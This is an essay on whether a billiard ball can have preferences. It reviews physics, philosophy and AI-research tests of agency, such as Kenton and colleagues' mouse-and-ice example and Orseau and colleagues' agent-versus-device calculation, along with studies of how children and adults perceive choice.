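Rovelli argues that the new information has to come from somewhere, and that this rise in entropy offsets it. In ordinary units, the rise must be at least k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Take N = 2, and suppose that the bodies are three billiard balls. One has been lying in the sun and is at 330 kelvin (57°C), and the other two are at 300 kelvin (27°C). Warming one of the two yields log₂2 = 1 bit, which costs at least k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. Each joule that passes between the balls raises the entropy by 1/300 − 1/330, or about 0.0003 joules per kelvin. The warm ball therefore has to pass on at least:

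9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ ÷ 0.000303 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

This is a tiny amount. A joule, which would warm a billiard ball by less than a hundredth of a degree, is about 30 billion billion times what is needed. The limit matters only for things not much bigger than molecules, or when the temperatures are almost equal. If they are exactly equal, ΔS is zero and no amount of heat is enough. Rovelli concludes that a world at a uniform temperature could not contain agents.

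The warm ball selects one of the two cool balls only in the sense that a tossed coin selects heads. If one of the cool balls were made of wax and would melt, the warm ball would be just as likely to touch it, because nothing in the model makes either outcome better or worse for anything. Drescher's agent, by contrast, changes direction when someone swaps the fruit and the cliff.

Rovelli treats choices that come from values or rules differently. When a chess computer picks a move by its rules, he says, the choice itself produces no entropy, because the rules have already settled the move. On his account, new information appears only where an agent's reasons don't settle the choice. Someone who predictably orders coffee because she prefers it to tea produces no new information by ordering it, though this is about as clear a case of choosing as there is. The model may well explain why we can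 affect the future and not the past, but it generates only unpredictability, which the roulette ball already had.

### Agents that model their surroundings

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) think Rovelli's definition is too weak. If any interacting system can be an agent, they see little reason to talk about agency rather than interaction. They propose that an agent must also take in information about its surroundings, organise it into a model, and use the model in later interactions.

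The simplest model they allow just sorts incoming information into categories. More complex agents have several models that affect one another, or store past patterns and give them different weights. The most complex can simulate situations that have never happened. Only these have much in common with Drescher's agents.

Barzegar and colleagues think that even very simple physical systems can meet their definition of an agent. A particle with no parts can't, because it has no internal structure in which to organise anything. But four electrons together could, and even a single electron could in principle, if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive. They also say that the answer depends on one's perspective, since an atom can qualify if we regard it as a group of particles, but not if we regard it as a single unit.

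This doesn't seem to exclude the billiard ball. A ball's sidespin depends on where the cue struck it and changes the angle at which the ball leaves the next cushion, so the ball carries information from one interaction that affects the next. Barzegar and colleagues would answer that an agent has to organise information, not just store it. That requirement is reasonable, but an electron has to meet it too, and having both a position and a spin doesn't amount to organising information.

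Their definition also leaves out preferences. They mention a rival account that defines agency as control by means of preferences, and describe it as more demanding than their own. So even if an electron did model its surroundings, that would not show that it had chosen anything.

### Is agency relative, like velocity?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience how to achieve a goal. Building on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, they say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to reach that goal. A frame is a set of decisions about what counts as meeting each condition, and they think people can reasonably decide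 differently about all four.

The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a held stick to show the difficulty with boundaries. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. According to Abel and colleagues, formal methods for finding the source of an action depend on which variables someone puts into the causal model, even though the source can seem more obvious than the boundary, as when a bird flaps its wings or a wrecking ball knocks down a wall.

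Goals are even easier to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts in the sense that its output changes when the input does, but not in the sense of changing its rule.

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary". One might infer that someone who calls a billiard ball an agent is as right as someone who denies that it is one.

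This doesn't follow, because the same reasoning fails for velocity. Newman's observers gave ball A different velocities before it met ball B, and the choice between their frames is also arbitrary. But nobody can assign the ball any velocity they like, because once they have picked a frame, a measurement gives the answer. Subtracting the observer's own velocity converts a figure from the table's frame into the observer's, and all observers agree that the gap between the balls is closing at 2 metres per second.

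Agency could be relative and measurable in the same way, and Abel and colleagues write of measuring it relative to a frame. But they have not yet defined frames mathematically, and there is no rule for converting an answer from one frame to another. Some of their frames also look more like definitions than standpoints. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat "meaningfully" pursues a goal may be using different cut-offs, a bit like two people who agree that a man's height is 180 centimetres but disagree about whether he is tall.

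People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can still agree on how it responds to changes. A working thermostat responds to an open window, while a stuck one does not. Similarly, a billiard ball does not respond to what a pocket is worth. These facts hold whatever we call the thermostat or the ball, and they are most of what people want to know when they ask whether either one chooses.

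Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could guide the choice. A frame in which rocks want to convince people that they are rocks would then be worse than one in which rocks have no such desire, because the desire adds no new predictions.

More than one description of a system might be equally useful. Donald Davidson compared different interpretations of a person's thoughts to Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison made the problem look too easy. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behavior well overall, but they sometimes disagree, perhaps about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each observer is right some of the time and treats the misses as noise. In such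 a case, Dennett thought, there may be no further fact about which theory describes what Ella really wants, and no formula converts one theory into the other the way a formula converts Fahrenheit into Celsius.

If he is right, what a person prefers can be relative in a way that velocity is not. But Brown and Jones are tied only because each could make money by betting on Ella. Nobody could make money by betting on what a billiard ball wants, at least against someone who had measured its speed and direction.

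## Can a billiard ball be given preferences, and what test would rule them out?

We can easily give a billiard ball preferences that it always satisfies. One way is to use a utility function that assigns 1 to the path a struck ball actually takes across the table and 0 to every other path it might have taken. The ball then maximises its utility. An even simpler function assigns 0 to every path, so that all the paths tie for best and the ball maximises its utility whichever way it rolls.

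Neither function is a preference in the sense of a ranking that helps explain what the ball does. Someone has to see where the ball goes before writing the first, and the second fits every path equally well. But the ball behaves exactly as something with those preferences would, so behaving that way can't be enough to have them.

### A goal for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every system can be described in a similar way, as having beliefs and wants. They look only at outward behaviour. At each step a system produces an output, perhaps at random, and receives an input. They then imagine surroundings that receive the outputs and return the inputs, where an event called success may happen at any step. These surroundings represent what the system believes, and success represents what it wants. The description fits if no other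 behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in these surroundings. They needn't resemble the real surroundings, because beliefs can be false.

Every system fits at least one description of this kind. If success never happens in the imagined surroundings, every behaviour has zero chance of success, so whatever the system does is as good as any alternative. This is the same as the earlier case in which every path has a utility of 0.

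For deterministic systems, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves the stronger result that whatever such a system does is the *only* best behaviour for some imagined surroundings. In the surroundings used for the proof, any departure from the system's actual behaviour leads to "doom", where success never happens. Suppose an ideal ball rolls for ever and has a one-in-two chance of success at each step while it keeps to its actual path. If it never leaves the path, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it leaves after three steps, its chance is only 1 − (½)³ = 0.875. Success must never become certain after a fixed number of steps, because the ball could then leave the path without reducing its chance of success.

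A system that behaves at random can't be the only best one. If it tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances for going left and going right, so at least one of those choices would do at least as well as the coin toss.

This construction gives the ball roughly the belief that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, and they admit that their framework can't yet pick out the better descriptions. The theorem therefore gives billiard balls preferences only in an empty sense. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer preferences from the fact that a thing's behaviour is the best way to reach some goal, since this is true of everything.

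### Does the ball prefer less action?

The principle of least action can look like evidence that lifeless things aim at something. The French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who announced a version of it in the 1740s, took it as a sign of God's wisdom. In the modern version of the principle, action is an object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the time its journey takes. On a level table, a billiard ball's potential energy never changes, so only its kinetic energy matters.

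Suppose that a 0.17-kilogram ball gets from one point to another 2 metres away in exactly 1 second. At a steady 2 metres per second, the action is:

½ × 0.17 × 2² × 1 = 0.34 joule-seconds

If the ball instead spent half a second at 1 metre per second and half a second at 3, it would arrive at the same time, but the action would be:

½ × 0.17 × (1² × 0.5 + 3² × 0.5) ≈ 0.43 joule-seconds

Steady motion in a straight line gives the smallest action of all, and this is also how the ball moves.

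The action is a much better candidate for a preference than the made-up utility function, because a physicist can write one formula in advance that covers every shot. But the calculation takes as given where and when the ball ends up. If the player had hit the ball differently, it would have ended up somewhere else, and the principle of least action would have described that path just as well. The principle restates the equations of motion, so saying that the ball *wants* a small action adds no predictions.

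A ball's actual path need not even have the least action. Suppose two points are 1.6 metres apart and each is 0.6 metres from the same cushion. A ball can get from one to the other in a second by going straight at 1.6 metres per second, or by travelling 2 metres at 2 metres per second and bouncing off the cushion on the way. Both paths obey the laws of motion. The straight path has an action of about 0.22 joule-seconds and the bouncing path 0.34, so a ball that preferred less action would never take the bouncing path.

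A ball swinging in a shallow bowl does not always take the path of least action either. Over any stretch longer than half a full back-and-forth swing, some slightly different paths have less action than the true one. The laws require only that the action be stationary, meaning that very small changes to the path barely change the action. Ground is level in this way both at the bottom of a valley and at the top of a mountain pass, where some of the nearby ground is lower.

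### Six tests

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests that require more than behavior that fits some goal. The table applies six of them to a struck ball, a ball in a bowl and an ordinary thermostat.

| Test | Struck ball | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches one end by varied means | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Returns to a target after a disturbance | Fails | Passes | Passes |
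| A goal gives the best description | Fails | Fails | Borderline |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless its designers count as part of it |
| Has internal states that work as beliefs | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Changes its own rule through its activity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Romeo and the iron filings

The philosopher and psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings near the start of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Filings fly towards a magnet, and Romeo moves towards Juliet in just as straight a line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds another way round. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it, whereas Romeo has a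 fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely. He took choosing the means to a future end as the mark of a mind.

The struck ball fails this test. If someone puts a block between it and the pocket, it bounces off at an angle that doesn't depend on where the pocket is. A slow ball in a bowl stays behind a low ridge, as the filings stay behind the card. A thermostat's only means of warming a room is closing a switch. If the heater's fuse blows, the switch stays closed while the room gets colder.

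A loose version of the test would wrongly count a ball dropped through a board full of pegs as having a preference, because it gets round every peg, usually by a different route each time, and always reaches the bottom. Gravity pulls the ball down the whole way, and the pegs only knock it sideways. Romeo can do more, because he can walk away from Juliet to look for a gate. The test can also miss a real preference. A prisoner in a sealed cell may want to get out as much as Romeo wants to reach Juliet, but has no means of escape to vary.

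Reaching the same place despite many unfamiliar obstacles is good evidence of a goal, because the routes have only their endpoint in common. It is weaker evidence of a preference. Romeo's climb shows that he is trying to reach Juliet, but testing whether he prefers her to something else would require offering him an alternative. A warehouse robot that finds a new route when a shelf blocks the aisle also passes the obstacle test, although somebody else chose its destination.

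### Coming back to a target

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint defined an optimising system as, roughly, any part of the world that reliably moves toward one of a few target states. Such a system should return to its target after a disturbance. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) quote Flint's definition in *Discovering Agents*.

One test for preferences is whether a system returns to the same outcome after being disturbed. A struck billiard ball fails. A nudge that turns its path by half a degree puts it 1.7 centimetres off course after 2 metres and 3.5 centimetres off after 4, and nothing brings it back. A ball in a bowl passes, since it settles at the bottom whichever way it is flicked. A thermostat passes too, because the room warms up again after someone has opened and closed a window.

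This test for preferences is far too weak, because a ball in a bowl passes it. The ball ends up at the bottom because it loses energy to friction and can't climb out, and no part of it detects how far it has to go. Flint suggested a further condition, redirectability, which roughly means that someone could give the system a different target. The ball meets this condition too, since tilting the bowl changes where it settles, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains. Kenton and colleagues object more generally that changing almost any part of a system will alter where it ends up. They add that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent. Here, it would be hard to choose between the ball, the bowl and the Earth.

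People can also have preferences without returning to a target. A woman who goes home after missing the last train to a concert still preferred the concert. This test detects a goal-like pattern, which a system can have without ranking anything.

### Device or agent?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour. A "device" description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. Bayes' rule then shifts the odds towards whichever description made the observed behaviour more probable.

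Here is a much simplified case. A counter on a grid can move in any of four directions. It takes 12 steps in a straight line, and each step brings it closer to a red square. Suppose the agent description is that the counter is heading for the red square and takes a correct step nine times in ten. The device description is that it moves at random. The probabilities of the 12 steps are:

Heading for red: 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

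Moving at random: 0.25¹² ≈ 0.00000006

If the odds were even beforehand, they are now about 4.7 million to one that the counter is heading for the red square.

If the counter is really a billiard ball, the agent description should be compared with the obvious device description, "keeps going straight", rather than with random motion. If "keeps going straight" is also right nine times in ten, it gives the 12 steps the same probability of 0.28, so the steps don't favour either description. But the agent description requires a particular goal square, while "keeps going straight" applies to a ball moving in any direction. If 100 squares were equally likely to be the goal and only the red one fits the path, the red square starts with a hundredth of the agent description's weight, and the odds become 100 to one in favour of going straight. If the ball goes straight 99 times in 100, the probability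 of the 12 steps rises to 0.99¹², or about 0.89, and the odds rise to roughly 300 to one. The ball will also roll past the red square, whereas something that wanted to be there would stop.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small maze with four coloured balloons in it. The device descriptions covered about 10¹⁴ rules, each based on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. The test still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say it wanted to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't among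 the four they allowed.

Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already explain. Similarly, saying that a ball in a bowl wants to reach the bottom doesn't explain why it rolls past the bottom and up the other side several times before it stops, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

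The test can go wrong because it is based only on what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Someone could describe it very briefly as stopping the water, and it does this as well as anything could. The triangle is an even better example. It had no goal, because the experimenters supplied its moves, yet it passed the test at 900 to one on its way to the magenta balloon.

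The theorem about doom is a problem here too, because if every possible goal were allowed and had equal weight, some goal would fit any deterministic behaviour perfectly. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by using a short list of goals in their experiments and by giving less weight to goals with longer descriptions in their general theory. The result then depends partly on the list and the weights, which they accept, calling it a subjective probability. A high score means only that a goal summarises the behaviour well, so the object that moved may not have that goal.

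### If the effects were different

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can set off left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

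(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

Setting off to the left gives 0.3, so the mouse sets off to the right. Suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Setting off to the right now gives (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.3, and setting off to the left gives 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left. A machine with the fixed rule "set off towards the side where the cheese usually is" would adjust if someone moved the cheese, but it would still set off to the right after the ice changed.

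A second experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A struck ball responds to many changes. It curves if someone tilts the table, for instance, because tilting changes the forces on it. This test instead changes only what the ball's motion will lead to, such as how many points a pocket is worth or whether there is a pocket there at all. If someone does this while the ball is rolling, the ball carries on exactly as before until it arrives. A ball in a bowl likewise rolls to the bottom whether a cushion or a hot coal is there.

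The thermostat also fails the test, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat closes its switch as usual, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say much the same about most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to a change in what the program's actions do, but the finished program usually doesn't.

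This extension means the test rules out fewer systems. A billiard ball together with its player would also pass, because the player would aim elsewhere if another pocket scored more. Natural selection might pass as well. If serine became poisonous, an *E. coli* cell would keep swimming towards it, but after many generations its descendants might avoid it. It would be odd to conclude that the lineage had wanted to survive.

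The result also depends on what the model of the system includes. Suppose a model contains the direction of the ball, the pocket it reaches and the points scored, but leaves out the player and the cue. Whenever someone changes which pocket scores and tells the player, the ball sets off in a different direction, so in this model the ball's direction looks like a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that omitting a decision from a model makes the things it influences look like decisions. Adding the cue corrects the mistake, because the ball's direction no longer responds to the points when the cue's stroke is held fixed. Their procedure can make other mistakes, such as identifying a person and a robot as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal.

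Even so, this is the best of the six tests for ruling out the ball's preferences. It mainly requires that what the system does depend on differences in outcomes, as it must if a ranking of those outcomes helps to explain its behaviour. The mouse switches sides because it ranks cheese above no cheese, so passing the test shows a preference by the plain definition. It doesn't show that the mouse thinks, which Locke would have required.

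It also doesn't show where the preference came from. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe what it calls functional agency. To have it, a system must act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper excludes thermostats because they don't represent outcomes and never adapt. But its definition covers only freedom in choosing the means, so a system could meet all three conditions while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

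### States that work as beliefs

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask whether each of a system's internal states can be read as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities about something outside the system. The reading is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, that state stands for the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Unlike the translation for Putnam's rock, which only has to work for one run, this reading has to work for every input it treats as possible.

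Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent must act to earn rewards without seeing the true state of the world. A system counts as an agent only if its states work as beliefs and its outputs are the best ones for some reward, given those beliefs.

Their example is a machine that stores a single number between 0 and 1. The number stands for the probability that something hidden is in state A and not in state B. Suppose that the number is 0.5. The machine then gives its second output, after which the hidden thing is in state A with a probability of 0.45. State A sends the first of two signals 90 per cent of the time, and state B sends it 40 per cent of the time. If that signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for A of:

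(0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own rule, which doesn't mention probabilities, replaces 0.5 with:

9/5 − 72 ÷ (5 × 0.5 + 60) = 0.648

The machine switches to its first output only when the number falls below about 0.119. Edward Sondik showed in 1978 that this rule gives the highest reward in the long run.

However, much simpler things can also have states that work as beliefs. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a counter that stores only how many more times one event has happened than another. A billiard ball's position could store the same information. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Someone tosses it repeatedly, moving the ball a centimetre right for each head and a centimetre left for each tail. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.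 When the ball is 3 centimetres right of its starting point, the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1. The ball's position therefore always matches the odds given by Bayes' rule, even though the ball has no knowledge of coins.

A struck ball can also meet the requirement about goals. We can imagine a second, hidden ball that gets the same knocks and always moves the same way, and a reward for matching it. If each state of the first ball stands for certainty that the second is in the same state, then every knock produces exactly the new belief that Bayes' rule requires, and the first ball always earns the reward. The same construction works for any deterministic system, including a ball in a bowl. A thermostat has a more natural interpretation, in which the bend of its strip stands for certainty about the present temperature and closing the switch earns a reward when the room is cold.

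Some systems fail the test. Virgo and colleagues show that if a system has finitely many states, and any state can follow any other whatever the input, the only consistent interpretation gives it the same belief in every state. This excludes systems that jump about at random, but not a billiard ball, whose motion isn't random.

The test probably excludes people, since nobody updates their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Biehl and Virgo say that approximate reasoning is outside the scope of their definition, and that not all agents need to be rational. They also don't claim that a system has only one correct interpretation. Passing the test shows only that someone can consistently describe a system as having beliefs and a goal, not that it has a preference.

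### A rule that changes itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because very different mechanisms can behave alike. They sort systems by how they process information:

- A Class I system has no memory. Its output depends only on the present input, perhaps scaled up or down, plus some noise.
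- A Class II system has internal states, so earlier inputs affect its response, but the rule it follows stays the same.
- A Class III system has a rule that changes as a result of its own earlier responses.

Writing T for the rule, I for the input and R for the response, and leaving out noise, they describe Class III like this:

R = T(I)

new T = G(old T, R)

G is whatever determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't say that all Class III systems are agents.

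A ball at rest on the table, a spinning ball and a ball in a bowl all follow fixed rules. The ball at rest is close to Class I, since a blow with twice the momentum makes it leave twice as fast. The spinning ball is in Class II because the way it comes off a cushion depends on how the cue hit it earlier. The ball in the bowl is also in Class II because its response to a push depends on how it was already moving.

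Thermostats are a problem for the scheme because Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under both Class I and Class II. Both classifications can be defended. A thermostat that switches at exactly 20 degrees has no memory. But many turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

Their example of Class III is a simulated circuit element based on the memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltages across it. Under a repeating signal, an ordinary memristor settles into a repeating response. The simulated element also adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity, so its response to the same signal slowly drifts.

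It is hard to say exactly where Class II ends. The equations for the adaptive element never change either, only the values of the quantities in them, so one could describe it as a fixed rule with more memory. Class III also contains some unlikely candidates for agency, such as the cloth on a billiard table. Balls that often roll along the same line wear a faint groove in the cloth. The groove guides later balls, which deepen it, so the way the cloth steers a ball changes as a result of how it steered earlier ones. Kagan and colleagues could reply that their condition is only a necessary one, and that the cloth lacks something else that agency requires.

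That reply means passing this test doesn't show a preference, or even a goal. The adaptive circuit element has target values for the average and variability of its own activity, but its designers chose them, just as a person chooses a thermostat's setting. And if preferences required Class III, the warehouse robot would have none because its program never changes, even though it ranks three routes and takes the quickest.

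## When people see moving objects as choosing

When people say that a cat chose the cushion by the fire, they judge without a formal test, relying mostly on how the cat moves and what they already know about it. Psychologists have studied which details matter for about eighty years, and their experiments help explain why a billiard ball looks passive and a cat doesn't. Whether the experiments can also show that the ball doesn't choose depends on how much we can learn about choosing from how people use the word.

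### One square bumps into another

In a book first published in 1946, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte described an experiment resembling a billiard-ball collision. A black square slides up to a red one and stops on contact, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Viewers say the black square knocked the red one away, although they are only looking at coloured shapes. Michotte called this the launching effect. Unlike Hume, he thought people sometimes directly see one thing make another move.

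Michotte's observers were often just himself and two colleagues. White (2025), in *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality*, ran 14 experiments based on his, using two groups of 50 students. The students rated how far they agreed with statements about what they had seen. Here are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, when White added a delay at the moment of contact or left a gap between the squares:

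| Change to the display | Black made red move | Red stuck to black briefly, then moved | Red moved independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Delay of 67 milliseconds | 6.2 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Delay of 200 milliseconds | 4.7 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Gap of 3 millimetres | 6.3 | Not asked | 3.9 |
| Gap of 25 millimetres | 3.9 | Not asked | 6.2 |
| Gap of 90 millimetres | 2.7 | Not asked | 7.3 |

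Michotte had reported that with a delay of about 150 milliseconds or more, observers saw the red square move independently. But even at 200 milliseconds, White's students mostly thought that the black square had caused the motion after a moment's sticking. A gap did far more than a delay to make the red square look as if it had set off by itself.

In another of White's experiments, the red square was already moving when a faster black square caught up with it. If the red square then doubled its speed, students mostly agreed that the bump caused its later motion. If it kept the same speed or dropped to half, they rated the independence of its motion at about 8 out of 10. Michotte had reported launching in these cases too. The students' impression of the half-speed case is odd as physics, since on a real table something must have slowed the red square down. Viewers also never mention that the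 red square stops the black one, although the forces in a real collision are equal and opposite. So the launching effect may help explain why Locke's one-way description of a collision seems natural, but it isn't evidence that the description is correct.

Small changes in timing can also make a shape look alive, though moving independently isn't the same as choosing. A shape that moves off just before another reaches it, for example, can seem to be running away. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, a study of children aged three to seven and adults, points out that timing helps people distinguish social causes from mechanical ones, and causes from coincidences.

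The wording of the question also matters. White discusses an experiment by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people watched a display with a 250-millisecond delay and rated whether one square "somehow" made the other move. Ratings were above 60 out of 100 when this was the first display people saw, but below the midpoint after they had watched an ordinary launch. White suspects that some people were at first reporting what they thought must have happened, not what they saw. Surveys about choice face the same difficulty in separating what people saw from what they inferred.

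### A bullying triangle and a disc that avoids detours

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked a first group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as people, and often wrote that the big triangle bullied the two smaller shapes until they escaped.

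The shapes in the film give many cues at once: they start moving by themselves, chase one another, and seem to wait. Experiments with infants have separated some of these cues. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds a small disc that repeatedly jumped over a block to reach a larger disc. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes a later version with nine-month-olds. Once the infants were used to the display, the experimenters removed the block. The small disc then either jumped as before or went straight across.

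Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the disc to take the shortest way to its goal. In the original study, infants who had first seen the disc jump when the block was not in its way did not look longer at the jump. This makes it less likely that infants just find jumping more interesting.

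Infants are also sensitive to how a motion starts. According to Flanagan and Kushnir, infants aged seven to twelve months expect that a person or another moving object has set an object going, unless they have already seen it start by itself. A struck billiard ball shows neither sign of choice, because the cue stick visibly sets it going and it never changes its route to suit an obstacle. The second reason is also why it fails William James's test for having a goal.

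An infant's gaze isn't enough to conclude that the infant sees the disc as choosing, because the infant could expect the disc to go straight without supposing that it could have done anything else.

### Could the ball have done something else?

In a 2004 experiment by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, an adult opened a box and either put a hand in until it touched the bottom or dropped a ball in. Children then said whether the adult, or the ball, had to touch the bottom or could have done something else. They overwhelmingly said that the adult could have done something else and that the ball could not. Kushnir, Wellman and Chernyak (2009), in *Preschoolers’ Understanding of Freedom of Choice*, knew of no other study that had asked four- and five-year-olds whether an agent could have done otherwise.

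The contrast between person and ball therefore appears early, well before children have heard of determinism. Nichols went further and argued that young children already think of people as agent causes, much as Goff does. In a second experiment, he told children to imagine that everything in the world had been exactly the same until a girl chose an ice cream, or until a pan of water boiled. Children were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to choose as she did.

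Kushnir and colleagues thought that the box experiment left a gap. Perhaps the children said yes because they were asked about a person, without considering whether the situation left the person any alternative. So they compared people with people. They told 20 four- and five-year-olds stories such as one about Mary, who is standing on a stool. In one version, Mary wants to step off and go down to the ground. In another she wants to step off and float in the air. Either way, she steps off and goes down. Here are the children's answers, together with those from a second experiment:

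| Situation | Could the person have done otherwise? | Children who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Character did an ordinary thing they wanted to do | Could have not done it | 15 of 20 |
| Character wanted something impossible | Could have done the impossible thing | 3 of 20 |
| Child drew a dot with a free hand | Could have drawn a line | 16 of 20 |
| Child drew a dot while an adult held the hand still | Could have drawn a line | 3 of 20 |

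Once Mary is falling, she is in much the same position as Nichols's ball, and most children thought she had no more choice about falling than the ball did. One child explained that people have no wings. So when children judge whether alternatives are possible, they consider what the situation allows as well as whether they are judging a person or a thing. They do this even when a person badly wants something else.

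The children were much better at answering these questions than at explaining their answers. Only two of the thirteen who gave the expected answer to both drawing questions mentioned anything psychological about the free drawing, such as being able to draw whatever they wanted. In later work by Kushnir and others, which Flanagan and Kushnir review, 84 per cent of children's explanations of why someone was free mentioned an alternative action, and only 4 per cent mentioned autonomy in general. Four-year-olds in that research tended to think that nobody can resist a tempting food or overcome a strong fear, but children increasingly accept that people can as they get older. How often children call an action free also varies between cultures, but they still explain freedom by pointing to alternatives.

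It is hard to tell which kind of alternative the children have in mind. A child who says that Mary could have stayed on the stool may mean only that she would have stayed if she had wanted to or, as Steward would, that she could have stayed even with every detail of her brain the same. Children's answers to the stool story fit both meanings. Nichols's ice-cream question was meant to separate them, but to answer it a small child has to imagine the whole world being exactly the same. Nahmias (2006), replying to Nichols, says that finding out what ordinary people think is possible is one of the hardest problems in this research. The results are good evidence that children connect choice with alternatives, but much weaker evidence that they reject determinism.

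### Robots that might disobey

A person differs from a ball in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference children respond to. Robots are useful because they have some of a person's features and lack others. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard showed 32 children aged five to seven a video of either a toy robot called Robovie or a boy called Billy. Robovie's programming made it play science games, and Billy always played them because his parents were scientists. The children then predicted what Robovie or Billy would do in three situations and said whether he "chose to" or "had to" do it.

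When nothing prevented it, nearly all the children expected Robovie and Billy to play the usual science game. When the science game was broken, they expected both to switch to a history game. When playing the science game would upset another child, they expected Billy to switch but were evenly split on whether Robovie would.

The children were no more likely to say "chose to" about Billy than about Robovie. This is weak evidence that they saw the two alike, because the groups were small and, in two of the three situations, the answers for both were close to half and half, as they would be if the children were guessing. In the third situation, where one game was broken, most children said that both Robovie and Billy "had to" play the other one.

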